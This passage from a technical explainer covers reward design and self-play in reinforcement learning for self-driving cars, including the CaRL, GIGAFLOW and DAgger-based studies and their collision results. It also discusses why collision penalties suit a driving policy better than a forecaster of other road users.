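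At 8 metres, both actions end in a crash. Once the value function has learned this, both advantages are zero and training favours neither action. Not braking at 9 metres gets the negative advantage, because braking there would still have prevented the crash. With a collision penalty on a single predicted position, training can't link the crash to that earlier decision.

The model must sometimes brake for this to work, because it can't learn from an action it never tries. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method, limits how much one batch of experience can change the model. If the probability of carrying on starts at 0.8 and the limit is 20%, a crash stops lowering that probability once it reaches 0.64.

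### When standing still pays best

A simple reward pays for progress and charges for collisions:

$$r_t = \Delta_t - C\,c_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the share of the route covered in step $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the penalty. A collision ends the trip.

Suppose a policy early in training crashes on 60% of trips, on average halfway along. With a collision penalty of C, its expected return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.5 − C), or 0.7 − 0.6C. A car that never moves gets zero, provided nothing hits it. With a penalty of 3, the early policy averages −1.1, so driving less can raise its return. A skilled policy that crashes on 1% of trips would average 0.965, but a model that has learned to stand still may never learn to drive that well. With a penalty of 100, even the skilled policy averages slightly less than zero. If no policy can crash on fewer than 1% of trips, standing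 still is the best policy.

The problem is worse without a progress term. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation. The reward contained only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, point out that a stationary car would be optimal under this reward in traffic that reacts. They give two reasons why the model drove anyway. It also learned from human driving, and the other cars in the simulator replayed their recorded paths, so they would run into a car that stood still.

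Jaeger and colleagues reward the car only for the percentage of the route it completes. Smaller violations, such as speeding, multiply the reward by a factor below 1. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 more point. A car that crashes halfway therefore keeps 49 of the 100 points, which is much better than standing still, but it misses the other 50. This means the car earns reward for driving from the start of training, and a crash forfeits a lot of reward once the car can finish routes.

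Rewards with more terms can encourage other unwanted behaviour. Roach, an earlier system, rewarded the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some versions learned to wait through the green light to collect this reward again at the next red. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data per update, Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while the score with their own simpler reward rose from 21 to 38. The simpler reward did worse with less data per update, so its advantage depends on having enough simulation.

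CaRL then trained on 300 million steps in the CARLA simulator and reached a driving score of 64. On 36 test routes, it hit other vehicles about 85% less often than Roach and 16% less often than PlanT, a model trained to imitate a rule-based driver. The rule-based driver had half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL, but it received advance information about the dangerous situations on each route.

### Driving among copies of itself

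*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no human driving data. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, fills synthetic towns with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and one network controls all of them. In this training, called self-play, the surrounding traffic reacts to the model and improves along with it.

Each agent has its own randomly chosen weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and so on. The network receives the weights of the agent it controls but not those of the others, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. The variety may also help with the standing-still problem, because agents with a small collision penalty have reason to keep driving even while they still crash often.

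Training covered more than a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres, and took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Most driving is uneventful and yields samples with an advantage close to zero, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of samples. In one test, several lanes had to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions, but those in the far lanes couldn't merge. After 100 billion steps, all the cars got through reliably.

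The model then drove in other simulators without further training. On nuPlan, which is built from recorded driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, or 1.3%. On Waymax, built from Waymo's data, it had 187 in 44,097, or 0.4%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every case and judged that the model could have avoided only five of the Waymax collisions and none of those on nuPlan. Many scenes began with two agents already overlapping, and in others a simulated car swerved into the model's car. These judgements are plausible, but the researchers were assessing their own system.

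They also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. This is little evidence of how the model would perform on real roads, because the test took place in GIGAFLOW itself, with less random disturbance than in training, and every other driver was a copy of the same model with its weights set for safety.

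*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's approach using the simulator PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models performed worse than GIGAFLOW, but the project made major changes to the training, so this isn't a strict test of the original result.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, for 500 million steps, and compared it with other planners in replayed and reactive traffic. The table gives each planner's scores for avoiding collisions, where 100 is best.

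| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 98.8 | 85.6 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 97.4 | 97.1 |

CaRL had fewer collisions than both imitation planners in both kinds of traffic, but hand-written rules did slightly better. A later version, trained on a billion steps, came close to GIGAFLOW's overall score in reactive traffic (93.1 against 93.8) with a thousandth of the experience. GIGAFLOW simulates each step much faster, so the total computation was similar.

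### Faults in the simulator

As GIGAFLOW's models improved, rare simulator bugs came to account for most of the remaining collisions and off-road events. Some maps had gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, and the simulator counted a car as off the road if one of its corners fell into a gap. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly watched videos of the failures, fixed the bugs and retrained the model, and each round also improved its results on outside benchmarks.

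Rules about fault can also distort the results. CARLA counts a collision against the car under test even when another vehicle hits it from behind. CaRL's two most common failures are being hit this way by a car running a red light at speed, and missing a turn, usually a motorway exit.

GIGAFLOW and CaRL also differ from real cars in that they receive the positions and speeds of nearby agents directly. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors can supply this information. GIGAFLOW adds some noise and hides some agents, but it largely omits the task of recognising agents in camera images.

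### From known positions to camera images

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) deal with this by training two models. A small teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion steps in 335,000 recorded nuPlan scenes. It loses up to 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed at impact. A larger student then learns to drive from simple rendered images of boxes and lanes. Rowe and colleagues train it with DAgger, letting the student control all the vehicles while the teacher supplies the next 4 seconds of driving from each state the student reaches. Finally, they adapt the student's image processing to real camera images.

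In the DAgger stage, the student has no collision reward, and Rowe and colleagues discard any teacher path that contains a collision. At this stage, the crashes are therefore negative examples only for the teacher, and the student learns from the teacher's resulting safe driving. This is much more efficient than applying reinforcement learning directly to the images. In a test with a smaller network, DAgger passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

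The student uses the same network design as DrivoR, so the cloned DrivoR is a good baseline. Rowe and colleagues tested the usual version and a simpler one that outputs a single path. The usual version chooses among 64 paths using a scoring network, which learns separately to predict each path's PDMS, including the collision penalty. The table gives their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions on navhard, where the second stage starts from displaced positions.

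| Model | Cloned, stage 1 | Self-play, stage 1 | Cloned, stage 2 | Self-play, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 paths | 98.8 | 99.4 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Single path | 96.1 | 90.2 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Both versions avoided collisions better from the displaced positions, where experience of recovery should help. But the single-path model became much worse at avoiding them from the recorded positions. Its overall score still rose from 25.5 to 29.5 because it stayed on the road more often and made more progress, so the overall score can improve even when collisions increase.

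On HUGSIM, the driving score rose from 35.7 to 38.5 with 64 paths and from 20.7 to 33.2 with one path. In the extreme scenarios, the 64-path model scored 21.6, against 32.5 for the cloned DrivoR. Rowe and colleagues found that DrivoR's speed sometimes let it outrun the attacking cars, while their more cautious model gave way and got stuck. Over all the scenarios, it collided at an average of 1.95 metres a second, compared with 5.27 for DrivoR.

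The single-path student scored 18.6 on HUGSIM when trained in the simulator with cloning, 30.1 with DAgger when it controlled only one car, and 33.2 with DAgger when it controlled all of them. Most of the gain came from training on states the student reached itself, and a smaller part came from the self-play traffic. One weakness of the method is that the teacher may brake for a car that the student's cameras can't show, so nothing in the student's input explains the braking.

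### When the reward leaves collisions out

Reinforcement learning can also make collisions more frequent. The reward in *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* has no collision term, and its effect on collisions depended on how the researchers combined five rewards, one for each of the older predictors. The best version averages these and subtracts a small amount when they differ:

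$$R = -\text{MSE}(\hat{s}, s) + 0.5\,(\mu - 0.05\,\sigma)$$

MSE is the mean squared error between the predicted and recorded paths. Each of the five rewards is the negative of the same error measured from one predictor's forecast. Their average is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$. The study compared this method with other ways of using the same five predictors on ETH and UCY.

| Use of the five predictors | Collision rate |
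|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.54% |
| Combining their forecasts directly | 3.67% |
| Training the model to copy their forecasts | 2.92% |
| Reinforcement learning, highest of the five rewards | 2.79% |
| Reinforcement learning, average reward | 2.37% |
| Reinforcement learning, average minus disagreement | 2.11% |

When training uses the highest reward across the predictors, a path needs to match only one of them. Suppose path A matches one of five predictors exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 from each of the others, while path B has a squared error of 0.2 from each of the five. The highest reward is 0 for A and −0.2 for B, so training favours A. The average reward is −0.4 for A and −0.2 for B, so training on the average favours B. This may explain why the average did better, but neither reward measures whether the path hits anybody.

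The study shows that the average ranks paths by their distance from the mean of the five forecasts. If some predictors pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, that mean can run into the pillar. Subtracting for disagreement doesn't help, because a path down the middle is about equally far from every forecast. The term for the recorded path has the usual averaging problem of squared error. The model continues to train on recorded paths between reinforcement updates and is penalized for moving away from its original predictions, which should limit these problems.

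The study gives no range across training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. According to the study, less varied predictions can lower the collision rate. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show how the model behaves once it has drifted.

### Keeping the behaviour human

A model trained only on reward can learn to drive in ways that are safe among copies of itself but strange to people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such models may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism in Waymo's simulation challenge, higher than several models trained on recordings, but a good realism score doesn't guarantee that people will be able to predict what the car will do.

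The usual response is to keep some form of imitation in the objective, as Lu and colleagues did. Human-Regularized PPO (2024) adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) continues this approach. *SPACeR* trains simulated traffic agents by self-play and rewards them for movements that have high probability under a large model of recorded traffic. It reports results competitive with the best imitation methods.

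A common way to do this is to subtract $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single decision, the best policy is then

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose human drivers take a narrow gap 30% of the time and otherwise wait, and $\beta$ is 1. If taking the gap is safe but earns 0.1 less than waiting, the model takes it 28% of the time, close to the human rate. If taking the gap leads to a crash and earns 4 less than waiting, the model takes it 0.8% of the time. Without the reference, the model would always wait in both cases.

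The formula also shows that the model can never choose an action to which the reference gives zero probability, however good that action is. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises imitation terms for tying self-play to the recorded behaviour, and *SPACeR* for needing a separate reference model. The reference is also least reliable close to a collision, because the recordings it learned from contain almost no such states. It would make sense to lower $\beta$ there so that the collision reward counts for more.

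### Forecasting people is a different task

A car should avoid collisions, but a forecaster should predict what people will do, including when they take risks. Suppose pedestrians step into the road in front of an approaching car 2% of the time. Training a forecaster with the penalty of 4 and the $\beta$ of 1 from the last example would lower its predicted probability of this to about 0.04%. The penalty could then cause a collision, because a car that relied on this forecast might not slow down. Simulated traffic used to test a car has the same problem, because simulated drivers who are too careful won't expose the car's faults.

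A collision reward is therefore safer for the model that controls the robot or car than for the one that predicts everyone else. Developers who use one for forecasting should check that close encounters are as common in the predictions as in recordings the model hasn't trained on, rather than aim for zero close encounters. They also have less evidence for this use. In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded paths, and Jaeger and colleagues found that pedestrians were particularly difficult for CaRL.
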